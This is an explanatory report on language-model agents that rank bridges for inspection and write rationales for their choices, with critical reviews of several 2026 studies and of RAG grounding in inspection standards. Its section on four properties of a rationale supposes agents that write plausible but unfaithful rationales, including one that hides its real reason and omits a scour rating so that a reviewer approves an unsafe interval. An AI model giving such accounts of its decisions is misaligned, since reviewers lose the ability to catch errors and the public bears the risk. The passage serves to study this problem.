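# Written Rationales from AI Agents in Safety-Critical Inspection: Producing, Grading and Reviewing Them

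## Inspection decisions, standards and written rationales

Safety-critical inspection is the regular examination of structures and equipment whose failure could injure or kill people, such as bridges, offshore platforms and nuclear installations. The organisations that own or regulate these assets rarely have enough qualified inspectors to examine everything closely at once, so they choose which assets to inspect, how soon and how thoroughly. Engineers call this inspection prioritisation and have long relied on fixed schedules, scoring formulas and professional judgment to do it. Software built on large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text) can now recommend an inspection interval and attach a rationale, a written justification that gives a human reviewer the reasons for the decision and cites the governing standard. A reviewer with a few minutes for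 each asset may rely heavily on the rationale, so it matters whether it gives the real reasons for the recommendation and whether it would read differently if the recommendation were wrong.

### Highway bridges and their ratings

Highway bridges in the United States are a convenient example because the government publishes both the data and the rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Highway Bridges* (2026) reports that public roads had 624,193 bridges longer than 20 feet in June 2025, of which 41,685 (6.7%) were in poor condition. Inspecting each bridge every two years would take about 312,000 routine inspections a year. Staffing limits how many inspections an agency can do, because *§ 650.313 Inspection procedures*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR, current to July 2026), requires a qualified team leader to be at the bridge and take part throughout every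 routine inspection.

That requirement belongs to the National Bridge Inspection Standards, the federal rules on who inspects highway bridges, how and how often. Congress ordered the standards in 1968, after the Silver Bridge over the Ohio River collapsed in December 1967 and killed 46 people. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), which oversees the standards, published the first version in 1971 and the latest revision in 2022, according to its *National Bridge Inspection Standards* page. States and federal agencies send their inspection results to a national database, and FHWA's *National Bridge Inventory* publishes each bridge's location, description, classification and general condition.

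An inspector rates the condition of a bridge's deck (the surface that carries traffic), superstructure (the beams or trusses under the deck) and substructure (the piers and abutments that support the rest) from 0 to 9. Allegheny County's *Roads and Bridges* describes a 9 as excellent, a 7 as good with some minor problems, a 4 as poor, with advanced deterioration of the main structural elements, and a 0 as out of service and beyond repair. The whole bridge is classed as good if its lowest component rating is 7 or higher, fair if it is 5 or 6, and poor if it is 4 or lower. Many poor bridges stay open, some with a weight limit, because a poor bridge is not necessarily unsafe. Officials close the bridges they judge unsafe.

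The ratings are judgments. *BridgeEQA* (Varghese, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well AI systems answer questions about bridge photographs, notes that the rating guidelines are qualitative and that expert inspectors typically agree to within one point. A one-point difference can move a bridge from fair to poor, or across a threshold that determines when it is next inspected.

### How soon and how thoroughly

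Most bridges have a routine inspection at least every 24 months. FHWA's *National Bridge Inspection Standards*, issued in May 2022, keeps that default but lets agencies set shorter or longer intervals. The table gives the main limits. A culvert is a pipe or box that carries water under a road, and scour is the erosion of a streambed by flowing water, often around a bridge's foundations.

| Longest routine interval | When it applies |
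|---|---|
| 12 months | Any of the deck, superstructure, substructure, culvert or scour ratings is 3 or lower |
| 24 months | The default |
| 48 months | Simplified method: condition and scour ratings of 6 or higher, plus tests of load capacity, fatigue-prone details, headroom and other features |
| 72 months | Rigorous method: a panel of experienced members, professional engineers among them, assesses the risk, and FHWA approves the process |

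The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Changes to Bridge Inspection and Evaluation Requirements* (2026), a January 2026 instruction for the Corps' own bridges, applies the current 12-, 24- and 48-month limits to the public bridges that the Corps reports to the national inventory, but does not adopt the 72-month option. States differ in how they use the longer intervals. According to TxDOT's *Routine Inspections*, Texas inspects most bridges every 24 months and qualifying concrete culverts and span bridges every 48. Nebraska also had 48-month intervals, but suspended them for some bridges in March 2026 because those bridges would otherwise not have been inspected under the new federal data specification until after June 2028, according to Nebraska DOT's *Notification of Extended Bridge Inspection Interval Suspension* (2026).

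Agencies also choose how closely to inspect a bridge. The eCFR's *§ 650.305 Definitions* describes a routine inspection as covering the physical and functional condition of the whole bridge, and an in-depth inspection as a close-up examination of particular members, which may bring the inspector within arm's length. An underwater inspection generally needs a diver. The owner can schedule a special inspection to check a single known or suspected defect. Sixteen commenters on the draft of the 2022 rule objected that a full routine inspection wasted public money when the serious damage was confined to one place. FHWA agreed, and the final rule allows a special inspection of that place instead.

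### From the calendar to risk

A calendar-based programme inspects every bridge at the same interval unless something is visibly wrong. Samsami and Khajehdehi (2026), in *Cognitive Agents for Bridge Inspection Prioritization*, repeat a long-standing complaint that this gives a new bridge the same attention as an ageing, deteriorating one, so inspectors may not be where they are most needed.

Risk-based inspection sets the interval by what could go wrong and how much it would matter. The federal definition of risk is "the combination of the probability of an event and its consequence", over the period between two inspections. Probability may be a measured frequency or a ranked category such as low or moderate. Consequence means the effect on safety and service if a form of deterioration advanced until it needed immediate action. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

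risk = probability × consequence

Suppose a country bridge has a 4% chance of serious deterioration before its next inspection and a consequence score of 1, while a motorway bridge has a 1% chance and a consequence score of 20. Their risks are 0.04 and 0.20, so the motorway bridge comes first, although it is less likely to deteriorate.

FHWA argues for this approach on the grounds that bridges typically deteriorate in a controlled and stable way, so an agency can inspect less often where risk is low and spend the time saved where risk is growing. It estimated that longer intervals would save between $131 million and $322 million over ten years after discounting, depending on whether 30% or 65% of eligible bridges moved from 24-month to 48-month intervals. Fifteen commenters disliked the rigorous method, with complaints including that it was "cumbersome" and "subjective". FHWA replied that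 the method was optional and was meant to direct limited resources better, with savings only part of that purpose. The complaint about subjectivity has some merit, since a panel's estimate of probability may be no more than a degree of belief, but that is also a reason to have the panel write down its reasoning.

Regulators in other sectors face the same shortage. The Dutch nuclear safety authority, the ANVS, has many licence holders and few inspectors, so it prioritises licence holders with higher expected risk, using risk profiles, outside circumstances and its inspectors' judgment. Verspeek (2026), in *The potential and risks of data-driven risk-based inspection for regulatory oversight*, a master's thesis done with the authority, simulated such a scheme. When conditions worsened for many licence holders at once, errors in the risk estimates made inspectors more likely to miss a high-risk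 case. Over time, better data helped more than choosing inspections partly at random. Ranking by risk depends much more on accurate risk estimates than inspecting by calendar does.

### Reasons on paper

Inspectors were justifying their decisions in writing well before language models could. Texas requires supporting comments for any condition rating of 7 or lower, according to TxDOT's *Recording Condition Ratings*, and inspectors back their ratings with photographs. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers requires the inspection report to include the rationale for any shortened inspection interval. For some of its bridges outside the national inventory, a manager who wants a longer interval despite a rating of 5 must write an assessment covering the bridge's material, age, traffic, exposure to salt and frost, and history of damage. Federal rules also require someone other than the person who completed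 an inspection report to review it for quality.

An AI-written rationale would be one more document in this paperwork for a responsible person to check. FHWA's *Questions and Answers on the National Bridge Inspection Standards* (2023) allows proven technologies to supplement inspectors and their methods but not to replace them. FHWA had drones and sonar in mind, and the answer does not deal with software that ranks bridges or drafts reasons, but the duty to inspect stays with people whether or not such software is used.

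### Agents, grounding and reasoning traces

A language-model agent is a language model run by software that gives it material for a task, lets it take steps such as looking something up, and collects the result in a fixed form. Varghese and colleagues built an agent that starts with a map of a bridge's inspection photographs. It can move to a neighbouring photograph, examine one closely or compare several, and it finishes with an answer, a condition rating and a list of the photographs that support them. Other agents are simpler. The one that Samsami and Khajehdehi ran on Connecticut's bridges takes in one bridge record and returns a priority score, an interval and a rationale.

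Grounding means giving the model the text of a standard, or recorded facts about the asset, to reason from, so that it relies less on what it learned in training. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a common way to do this when the documents are too long to supply whole. Software searches a document store for passages that match the case and adds them to the prompt, the text the model receives, before the model writes its answer. When a rule changes, the developers replace the document without retraining the model.

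Retrieving the right passage makes a sound answer easier to produce, but Samsami and Khajehdehi put it strongly when they describe retrieval as constraining the model to reason within engineering guidance. The model can still misread or overlook the passage, and the passage may be out of date. For example, the Congressional Research Service report, updated in April 2026, still describes states requesting FHWA's approval for 48-month intervals, a step that the 2022 rule removed. An agent that retrieved this report could accurately cite a respectable source for a requirement that no longer exists.

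Many models also produce a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that comes before the answer. A rationale is the justification attached to the decision for someone else to read. The two can differ. For example, the trace might discuss a bridge's previous inspection interval at length while the rationale mentions only its condition ratings. The trace may also omit some of what influenced the answer, so a reviewer who has read it still cannot assume that the rationale gives the real reasons for the decision.

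### Four properties that come apart

Suppose an inspector has rated a river bridge's deck and superstructure 7, its substructure 6 and its scour condition 3, and the scour is widespread. The bridge's last inspection interval was 48 months. Because of the scour, federal limits cap the next interval at 12 months.

A correct decision here is an interval of 12 months or less. A rationale is plausible if it convinces the reader, and faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that drove the decision. It is verifiable if it helps a reader tell a right decision from a wrong one, which researchers call error verifiability. If an agent chose 12 months because of the scour, and wrote that a scour rating of 3 limits the interval to 12 months, its decision would be correct and its rationale would be plausible, faithful and verifiable, though each of these four properties can also occur without the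 others.

Suppose the agent chooses 12 months because of the scour but writes that the deck is in poor condition. The decision is correct, but the rationale is unfaithful and will not convince anyone who knows the bridge. A reviewer who looks up the deck rating and finds a 7 might overrule the agent, throwing out a correct decision.

Now suppose the agent recommends 48 months only because that was the previous interval. It writes that the deck, superstructure and substructure all meet the threshold of 6, and that the standard allows up to 48 months for bridges in such condition. The ratings are accurate, the provision exists, and the paragraph sounds like an engineer wrote it. The rationale is plausible, but it omits both the scour and the agent's actual reason for choosing 48 months. A reviewer could check every figure in it and still approve an interval four times too long.

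A rationale can be faithful without being persuasive. Suppose an agent recommends a 24-month inspection interval and explains that the bridge's record resembles those of other bridges on that interval. If the resemblance did produce the answer, the explanation is faithful, but few engineers would find it persuasive. The agent could give the same explanation for another bridge where 24 months is correct, so it doesn't help a reviewer tell a wrong recommendation from a right one.

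The odd case is a rationale that is only verifiable. The agent again gives the old 48-month interval, but now writes that the scour rating is 3 and that the standard permits 48 months at that rating. The decision is wrong, the stated reason played no part in it, and a bridge engineer would find the claim absurd. But the rationale states the relevant rating and the rule it cites, so anyone who opens the standard will see the mistake.

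The four properties therefore need different tests. An expert grading how convincing a rationale is could give high marks to the paragraph that left out the scour. Testing faithfulness requires evidence of what influenced the decision, which the text alone cannot provide. Error verifiability can be tested only by observing how readers respond to a mix of right and wrong decisions.

Anyone who wants to use these agents needs to know whether they can write rationales that apply the right facts and rules to real assets, whether experts endorse those rationales, and whether the rationales help people catch the agents' mistakes.

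## Choosing the decision and testing it against outcomes

Reviewers can't judge a rationale for a bridge's place in the queue without knowing what the queue is for. Age and heavy traffic are good reasons to expect a deck to wear, but they have no bearing on whether a flood will undermine the piers. The agency therefore has to define the event it wants to catch before anyone reads a rationale. It also has to check that this event happens more often to bridges near the top of the queue than to the rest. If the event doesn't, a well-written rationale does harm by giving reviewers a reason to trust a ranking that is no better than random.

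Samsami and Khajehdehi made this check on their Connecticut agent in July 2026. They knew of no earlier study comparing a language-model agent's inspection priorities with what later happened to the assets.

### The Connecticut test

The data came from the National Bridge Inventory's annual releases for 2020 to 2025, each of which has about 4,360 Connecticut records. The sample excluded culverts, which don't receive separate deck, superstructure and substructure ratings. The final sample was the 3,389 bridges that appeared in all six years and had all three ratings in both 2020 and 2021. These bridges were 55 years old on average, and the median bridge carried 8,100 vehicles a day.

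The 2020 ratings served as a pre-period, showing how each bridge's condition was changing before the decision year, 2021. Every method ranked the bridges as they stood in 2021, and the ratings from 2022 to 2025 showed how their condition changed afterward.

The study compared four methods. The calendar baseline represents current practice, with a 24-month inspection interval for every bridge and a flag on those in poor condition. The rule-based index adds up condition, recent change in condition, age, traffic and truck traffic using fixed weights, with the largest weight on condition. The statistical learner is a set of decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the trees before it. The researchers trained it on four-fifths of the bridges, used it to rank the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every bridge had been ranked. The agent gave 3,365 of the bridges a priority score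 from 0 to 100, and the comparison covers those bridges.

To score each bridge, the learner was trained on the outcomes of other Connecticut bridges between 2021 and 2025, but not on that bridge's own outcome. No agency could have had this information in 2021. Samsami and Khajehdehi treat the learner's results as a ceiling on what the data can predict.

They defined deterioration in three ways:

- **Any decline:** at least one of the three ratings fell by a point or more between 2021 and 2025. This happened to 24.6% of the bridges.
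- **Deck decline:** the deck rating fell by a point or more. This happened to 11.1%.
- **Crossing into poor:** a bridge in fair or good condition became poor. This happened to 2.2%.

A drop counted only if it lasted until 2025. The percentages are base rates, the share of all bridges that had the outcome, so an agency that picked bridges at random could expect to be right that often.

### How well the methods ranked

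The main measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that the method gave a randomly chosen bridge that deteriorated a higher priority than a randomly chosen bridge that did not, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than chance, and anything below 0.5 means the method tended to give higher priority to the bridges that did not deteriorate.

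| AUC | Any decline | Deck decline | Crossing into poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar baseline | 0.485 | 0.486 | 0.500 |
| Rule-based index | 0.476 | 0.472 | 0.709 |
| Statistical learner | 0.594 | 0.615 | 0.521 |
| Agent | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.705 |

Precision at depth k is closer to what an inspection manager needs. It is the share of the first k bridges on the list that went on to have the outcome. The study used a depth of 300, about 9% of the bridges. Multiplying each precision by 300 gives the approximate number of deteriorating bridges that a team would have reached:

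| Found in the first 300 places | Any decline | Deck decline | Crossing into poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 74 | 33 | 6 or 7 |
| Calendar baseline | 57 | 24 | 7 |
| Rule-based index | 54 | 23 | 12 |
| Statistical learner | 112 | 69 | 7 |
| Agent | 42 | 19 | 5 |

For predicting any decline and deck decline, picking bridges at random would have worked better than following the agent or the index. Both ranked bridges in bad condition near the top, but those bridges were no more likely than others to lose another rating point. Owners may also have repaired some of the worst bridges, which would raise their ratings. The only repair history the methods had was the year of any reconstruction.

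The AUC results are very different for crossing into poor, where the agent and the index both score above 0.7. This is partly because a bridge whose lowest rating is 5 needs to lose only one point to become poor, while a bridge whose lowest rating is 7 needs to lose three. Any method that ranks worse bridges first will therefore score fairly well. The study has no baseline that ranks bridges by their lowest rating alone, so it doesn't show how much the agent and the index add.

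The agent's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the index's, although the agent never saw the formula. Samsami and Khajehdehi conclude that the agent's reasoning recovers the signal an engineer would write into a formula by hand. They may be right, but two methods that both depend heavily on the condition ratings will agree closely however they arrive at their scores. Either way, an agency that wants only a ranking can use the index, which is cheaper to run and easier to check, so the case for the agent has to rest on its rationales.

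Samsami and Khajehdehi emphasise that the two interpretable methods beat the opaque learner at predicting which bridges would cross into poor condition. But each round of training included only about 60 bridges that had crossed, and the researchers did not tune the learner exhaustively. It also had the condition ratings that helped the other two methods, so its AUC of 0.521 may mean that it was poorly fitted rather than that opaque models do badly at the task.

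The paper also reports conflicting AUCs for the learner. Its conclusion gives 0.68 for deck decline and 0.83 for crossing into poor, but its results table gives 0.615 and 0.521. If 0.83 were right, the learner would be the best method on all three outcomes and the claim about interpretable methods would be false. The abstract and the text of the results section match the table, so the table's figures are safer to use. Anyone planning to rely on the comparison should rerun it from the public data.

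### The first 300 places

About 74 of the 3,365 bridges fell into poor condition. An agency that inspected the agent's first 300 bridges would have reached about five of those 74. The index's first 300 would have included 12, even though the two methods' AUCs are almost identical.

This is possible because AUC counts every correctly ordered pair equally, wherever the pair is on the list. Moving a sound new bridge from place 2,000 to place 3,000 raises the AUC but makes no difference to a team that stops at place 300. Suppose that five of the crossing bridges are in the first 300 places, 61 are spread evenly over the next 1,200, and eight are spread over the remaining 1,865. The list's AUC is then 0.70, about the same as the agent's. A team could use such a list to identify bridges that can wait, but it would be a poor guide to which bridges to visit first.

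Bridges that were already poor in 2021 might explain the shape of the agent's list. They cannot become poor, so each one near the top takes a place from a bridge that could. FHWA's *Bridge Condition by County 2020* (2020) counts 248 poor bridges among Connecticut's 4,357 at the end of 2020. The American Society of Civil Engineers' summary *Connecticut 2024 Infrastructure Facts* (2024) puts the share at 5.3% in 2021, using the older term "structurally deficient". Both figures include culverts. At the 2021 rate, the 3,365 bridges in the comparison would include about 180 poor ones.

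The agent seems to rank bridges in poor condition first. Of the ten example bridges the paper lists, the only poor one received the agent's highest score, 72, ten points above the next. The index gave that bridge the same score as one in fair condition. If 180 of the agent's top 300 bridges were poor, its five successes would have come from the other 120. That rate, about 4%, is nearly twice the base rate and would largely explain the puzzle.

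The calendar baseline's results count against this explanation. That method distinguishes bridges only by whether they are flagged as poor. If the comparison had included the 180 poor bridges, the baseline would have ranked them all above every bridge that later crossed. Its AUC would have been about 0.47, and its top 300 would have contained about three crossings. Its actual AUC was 0.500 and its top 300 contained about seven crossings, as expected if no bridge was flagged and all of them tied. So Samsami and Khajehdehi appear to have left out the poor bridges when they scored this outcome, even though their table gives 3,365 bridges for all three outcomes. If so, bridges that were already poor cannot explain the agent's weak results.

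Tied scores are another possible explanation. The agent gave the ten example bridges only five different scores, including 42 four times and 62 three times, while the index gave them nine different scores. If hundreds of bridges have the same score as the 300th bridge, an arbitrary factor such as their order in the data file may decide which of them make the list. Breaking the ties at random many times would show how much this matters.

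With so few crossings, the difference between the agent's five and the six or seven expected by chance could also easily be due to luck. The gap between five and 12 is stronger evidence of a real difference, but the paper gives no confidence intervals for it. The results offer no evidence that the agent's first 300 places were better than a random choice, and are too limited to show that those places were worse.

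### When the rating changes and the bridge does not

All three outcomes depend on ratings that inspectors assign by judgment. In an FHWA trial, 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies assessed the same test bridges. From the results, Phares, Washer and colleagues estimated in *Routine Highway Bridge Inspection Condition Documentation Accuracy and Reliability* (2004) that 95% of ratings for a main component would fall within two points of the average. Only about 68% would fall within one point, so the common claim that experts agree to within a point is somewhat overstated.

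With a spread that wide, a deck's rating can fall even when the deck has not deteriorated. If two inspectors independently rated the same unchanged deck, and their ratings varied as much as in the trial, the second rating would be at least a point lower than the first more than a third of the time. Recorded ratings probably vary less, since an inspector can usually consult the previous report. But a one-point drop may still reflect a change of inspector, and no method can predict such a drop from a bridge's age, traffic and materials.

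Samsami and Khajehdehi tried to reduce the problem by ignoring drops that later reversed. The rule removes some noise but works poorly at the end of the period. Most bridges are inspected every 24 months, but the inventory comes out every year, so the 2024 and 2025 entries for a bridge often record the same visit. A strict rating from that visit would appear in both years and count as a lasting decline.

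The pattern of declines is consistent with a lot of noise. Bridges whose lowest rating was 5, 6, 7 or 8 declined at nearly the same rate, between 24% and 27% over four years, and no single recorded factor had an AUC above 0.53 for predicting any decline. Samsami and Khajehdehi attribute much of this to inspection timing and differences between inspectors. Real wear could also produce similar rates, because bridges in good condition age too. The learner had some success predicting declines by combining many weak factors, so the declines are not all noise.

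A drop into the poor class has the same weakness as an outcome. For a bridge whose lowest rating is 5, it is also a one-point change, and a stricter inspector can cause it. Its advantage is that it has consequences whatever the cause, because the bridge's official class changes and the owner has to respond.

### Scoring priority from photographs

*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models for Understanding Current Damage and Scoring Priority* (Yasuno, 2026) describes a system that starts from photographs of bridge damage, rather than the coded records Connecticut's agent used. The photographs come from Japan, where engineers must inspect bridges up close every five years. A vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, describes the damage. Software then picks out details such as the affected part, the type of damage and its severity. A fixed formula turns these into a score between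 0 and 1 and one of five repair priorities, with severity carrying 40% of the weight and damage type 35%.

Yasuno trained versions of the model on up to 4,000 photographs paired with inspectors' notes and tested them on 800 others. A filter rejected 73 of the test cases, mostly because the description was too short or repetitive. A second language model then judged the remaining 727 descriptions and passed every one.

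All 727 received the same score, 0.54, which put them in the middle priority level. The model produced a stock description whatever the photograph showed. Every text mentioned the main girder, and almost every text mentioned exposed reinforcing bars and concrete breaking away. Yasuno acknowledges that the index cannot help anyone schedule repairs. Its AUC would be 0.5 for any outcome, because every pair of bridges is tied.

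The checks on the text had missed this. The descriptions had an average similarity of 0.69 to the inspectors' own notes, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, which counts as acceptable and usable for triage under Yasuno's grading scheme. A stock description can score well on this measure if many of the real notes resemble it. A reviewer who read one description at a time could also have found it reasonable, because the fault becomes obvious only when someone looks at the scores together. The model was small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and a stronger one might well describe each photograph properly.

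### What the agency has to settle

The agency should choose which outcome to predict based on what it would do in response. A drop into poor condition is a better target than any decline, but the Connecticut study measured it over four years, long enough for two routine inspections. An agency setting the next interval needs to know what is likely to happen before the next visit. It also needs to decide how the test will account for the consequences of failure. The agent and the index both consider traffic, so they will score worse on a test that counts only deterioration when they rank a busy bridge above a quiet one that is more likely to deteriorate. The agency can either score probability and consequence separately or give more weight to the bridges whose failure would matter most.

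The baseline should be the best simple method available. The agent's AUC of 0.705 for predicting which bridges would cross into poor condition is no improvement on the index, though it would look like a clear success if compared only with the calendar. In the first 300 places of its ranking, the agent also found fewer than half as many of the bridges that crossed as the index did.

The list should contain as many bridges as inspectors can visit. An agency with time for 100 extra inspections should measure precision at 100 and count how many deteriorating bridges rank below the top 100. A longer list catches more of them but requires more inspections. In Verspeek's simulation of Dutch nuclear inspections, adding inspectors quickly reduced the number of missed high-risk cases but did not make the inspections more efficient. None of the changes Verspeek tried, including better data, eliminated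 missed cases.

The cost of a miss determines whether a given precision is good enough. Wiese (2026), in *Forecasting the Fracture*, trained a model on national inventory data from 2020 to 2024 to estimate each bridge's chance of falling into poor condition within a year. Wiese then chose the cut-off for action by weighing the expected cost of failure against the cost of early maintenance. The simulated savings were modest and depended heavily on the model's precision.

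The same reasoning applies to inspections. An extra inspection is worth its cost when

probability of the event × cost of missing it > cost of the inspection

Suppose an extra inspection costs $5,000, and finding a bridge that is about to become poor saves $200,000 in later repairs. The inspection pays if the chance of finding one is above 2.5%. Three hundred inspections cost $1.5 million. At the Connecticut rates, using the index's list would save $2.4 million in repairs, a net gain of $900,000, while using the agent's list would save $1 million, a net loss of $500,000. These costs are invented, and the calculation assumes that every early find saves the full amount. If a miss cost $1 million instead, inspecting from any of the lists would pay, even a random one, and the agency would benefit more from inspecting more bridges than from debating which ranking to use.

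## Grounding the agent in the standard

If the case for the Connecticut agent depends on its rationales, the rationales have to cite the right rules. Those rules are in federal regulations, manuals and coding guides, several of which have more than one edition. To ground an agent in them, developers have to choose the right documents, divide them sensibly and give the model the relevant passage.

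### From document to citation

For the river bridge described earlier, with its scour rating of 3 and previous interval of 48 months, the agency first chooses the documents that govern the next interval and notes the edition of each. Software then splits the documents into passages called chunks, often a few hundred characters long. It converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and stores it in an index with labels such as the document and clause number.

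When the agent reaches this bridge, the software converts its query into an embedding too and looks for the closest chunks. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

Here q is the embedding of the query and c is the embedding of a chunk. The closer the result is to 1, the more similar the two texts should be in meaning. The software puts the best matches into the prompt along with the bridge's record. The model can then compare the scour rating of 3 with the rule that caps the interval at 12 months, make its recommendation and cite the clause.

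A passage can resemble the query without being the rule that applies. The provisions for 12-month and 48-month intervals use much the same vocabulary, and a query that mentions the bridge's previous interval may bring up the wrong one. Labels reduce this risk. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) describes a system that checks building designs against two Chinese codes. The system labels each passage with the types of structure it covers and searches only the matching passages. If none match, it searches everything, so it can still return a clause meant for another type of structure.

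When a design fails a check on its construction details, that system retrieves the relevant clause and copies the code number, clause number and an excerpt into the report, so a reviewer can read the rule without looking it up. But the system searches for the clause only after the design has failed, so the citation supports the finding without having produced it.

### What the text adds

Samsami and Sayed (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models (LLMs) in Agency Standards*, measured how much a model gains from having the document. They wrote ten questions on each of seven public documents for construction inspectors, including a scaffolding guide, an asphalt specification and a set of safety drawings for one Connecticut bridge. Three inexpensive models answered the questions under three conditions:

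- **Closed-book:** the model received only the question.
- **RAG:** the model also received the five best-matching chunks, each up to 700 characters long.
- **Full document:** the model received the question and the whole source document.

Each model answered the same questions every time, so differences between conditions should come from the supplied text. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5, in fair agreement with an engineer who rated a sample, using the formula

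score = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.25 × relevance + 0.15 × clarity + 0.10 × terminology

| Model | Closed-book | RAG | Full document | Unacceptable answers with RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.64 | 4.12 | 4.42 | 7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.74 | 4.17 | 4.45 | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.64 | 3.95 | 4.22 | 19% |

RAG raised the average score by 1.31 to 1.48 points over closed-book answers, and full documents raised it by 1.40 to 1.66. Accuracy makes up only half of the score, so a completely wrong answer can still get a 3 if it is relevant, clear and uses the right terms. The share of unacceptable answers (those with an accuracy score of 1 or 2) is easier to interpret, and it fell from 56–64% for closed-book answers to 7–19% with RAG.

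Some of those unacceptable answers were harmless. When asked which engineer the second drawing named, all three models replied that they didn't have the information. Those replies received the lowest accuracy score, and so did Claude Haiku's answer that a safety cable on the bridge project was 5/8 inch in diameter, which could mislead an inspector because the drawings specify 3/8. Samsami and Sayed write that the models rarely declined to answer, but five of the nine closed-book answers they print are refusals or requests for more information. Those nine may not be typical, so the share of dangerous answers remains unclear.

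Full documents scored only 0.11 to 0.17 points higher than RAG on the questions where both were possible, and the difference was statistically significant for one of the three models. Full documents also used about 35 times as much input, roughly 31,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question compared with 900. The full-document condition left out a 247-page manual on testing materials because, at about 175,000 tokens, it was too long to supply whole in this study. RAG could still search the manual, but its average score there was 3.25, the lowest for any document. Models that accept longer prompts would raise this limit, but an agency would still pay for the extra text with every question.

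RAG can also fail after retrieval. Given the retrieved chunks, two models correctly named the engineer on the second drawing and Gemini did not. Samsami and Sayed attribute this error to the search missing the relevant text, but the search depended only on the question, so all three models should have received the same five chunks. Gemini replied that the information did not list an engineer for the second drawing, which suggests that it read the same text more literally.

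RAG helped most where the models scored lowest without it, adding 2.37 points on the bridge drawings but only 0.55 on a widely available digest of federal safety rules. Part of the difference is that a low starting score leaves more room to improve. Supplying local documents first still makes sense, because a model is less likely to have been trained on them.

The study is weaker evidence about inspection decisions. Sixty-six of the 70 questions were about something stated directly in the document, such as a measurement or a testing frequency, and the search covered only the document that contained the answer. An agent setting a bridge's inspection interval has to find the governing document, combine several conditions and notice exceptions. The four remaining questions are too few to show how well grounding helps with that.

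### Keeping a rating with its item number

Splitting a document every few hundred characters can separate a rule from the heading that gives it meaning. FHWA's 1995 Coding Guide assigns an item number to each recorded fact about a bridge and lists the possible codes underneath. If a cut falls halfway down the scale for Item 60, the substructure, the heading and the good ratings go into one chunk, and the poor ratings go into another without the item's name. A line for code 3 in that second chunk could mean a substructure in serious condition or, under Item 113, a bridge vulnerable to scour.

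*Edge-Based Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Autonomous FHWA Bridge Inspection Compliance* (Darji and Darji, 2026) describes a splitter that avoids this. It is part of BridgeGuard, an agent that runs on a local computer without internet access. The splitter treats each item heading and the text up to the next heading as one section. If the section contains a rating scale, the software stores the description and the scale as two chunks and labels both with the item number. In another version, the software searches small chunks but gives the model the full text of the item.

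Darji and Darji report that chunk integrity, roughly the share of chunks that keep an item's text together, was 94.2% for section-aware splitting and 28.4% for fixed-length splitting. In a test of 20 questions, the first five search results contained 57.5% of the relevant chunks on average with section-aware splitting and none with fixed-length splitting. The zero is misleading because the fixed-length chunks had no item labels, so they could not count as relevant even if they contained the right words.

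Darji and Darji also report 1,112 chunks, far more than the published method should produce. The method makes at most two chunks for each heading, so a guide with just over 130 items should produce fewer than 300. The splitter may have treated references to other items as headings, in which case it would have cut some sections in the wrong place.

Even when the guide is split cleanly, some items depend on others. In its corrections to the guide, FHWA rewrote Item 113 so that a scour code of 2 or lower also calls for revising the substructure rating to match. An agent that retrieves only the substructure item will miss this instruction. Developers can have the software follow such references and add the linked items to the prompt.

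### Delaware's 483 deficient bridges

Darji and Darji tested how well BridgeGuard identified structurally deficient bridges among all 874 Delaware bridges in the 2023 inventory and 200 bridges from Texas. It matched the reference labels for 99.77% of the Delaware bridges and all of the Texas ones. It cited the right item for 480 of the 481 bridges it flagged in Delaware and all 100 it flagged in Texas.

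The task needs very little reasoning, since a spreadsheet can pick out every bridge with a main component rated 4 or lower. BridgeGuard's model doesn't have to compare the numbers, because the tool that fetches the bridge record adds a verdict to each rating before the model starts to reason. For example, the tool labels a substructure rating of 2 as non-compliant and below the threshold.

BridgeGuard's accuracy was not significantly different from that of a fixed rule (p = 0.48). Darji and Darji had used the rule's formula to create the Delaware labels, so the rule was certain to score 100% and BridgeGuard could at best tie with it. The test uses only bridges on which the two methods disagree, and there were only two, too few for any result to be significant. BridgeGuard closely reproduced the rule, but it took about 18 seconds per bridge.

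Without its search tool, BridgeGuard flagged no bridges, which Darji and Darji take as confirmation that retrieval is necessary. But if the bridge records still included verdicts, the model could identify the ratings that were too low without the guide. It may have stopped because its instructions required it to consult the guide before flagging a bridge.

A more serious problem is that, under the labels, 483 of Delaware's 874 bridges, or 55%, are deficient. Darji and Darji's own national figures, 46,000 of 617,000, imply about 7%. FHWA's *Bridge Condition by Posting Status 2023* (2023) also lists 874 bridges in Delaware, but only 11 are poor, with 323 good and 540 fair. Definitions don't explain the difference, since FHWA's *Tables of Frequently Requested NBI Information* defines poor and structurally deficient by the same threshold from the 2018 data onward.

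If FHWA's count is right, at least 472 of the 483 labels are wrong. At most 11 of the 481 bridges that BridgeGuard flagged were really deficient, so at most 2.3% of its flags were correct, and its overall accuracy was at most 46%.

Darji and Darji do not explain the figure and treat 55% as Delaware's natural rate when they draw a smaller sample for another test. The threshold appears sound, because BridgeGuard's answers matched the official labels in Texas. An error in loading or reading the Delaware data seems a more likely cause. BridgeGuard and the labelling formula would then have agreed because both used the same faulty ratings.

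The Texas result is more trustworthy, but the sample was small and half its bridges were deliberately chosen to be deficient. By contrast, Reason Foundation's *29th Annual Highway Report* places Texas among the states with the lowest share of deficient bridges in 2023. BridgeGuard raised no false alarms on 100 sound bridges, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Across the state's 56,000 bridges, that rate would mean more than 1,600 false alarms.

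The citation score did not show the problem in Delaware. At least 469 of the 480 flags with a supposedly correct citation were on bridges that FHWA did not class as poor. A reviewer who looked up the cited item would have found it in the guide, with a scale that matched the rating in BridgeGuard's record. Only a check against another copy of the inspection data would have revealed the mistake.

### Real clauses, applicable clauses and correct decisions

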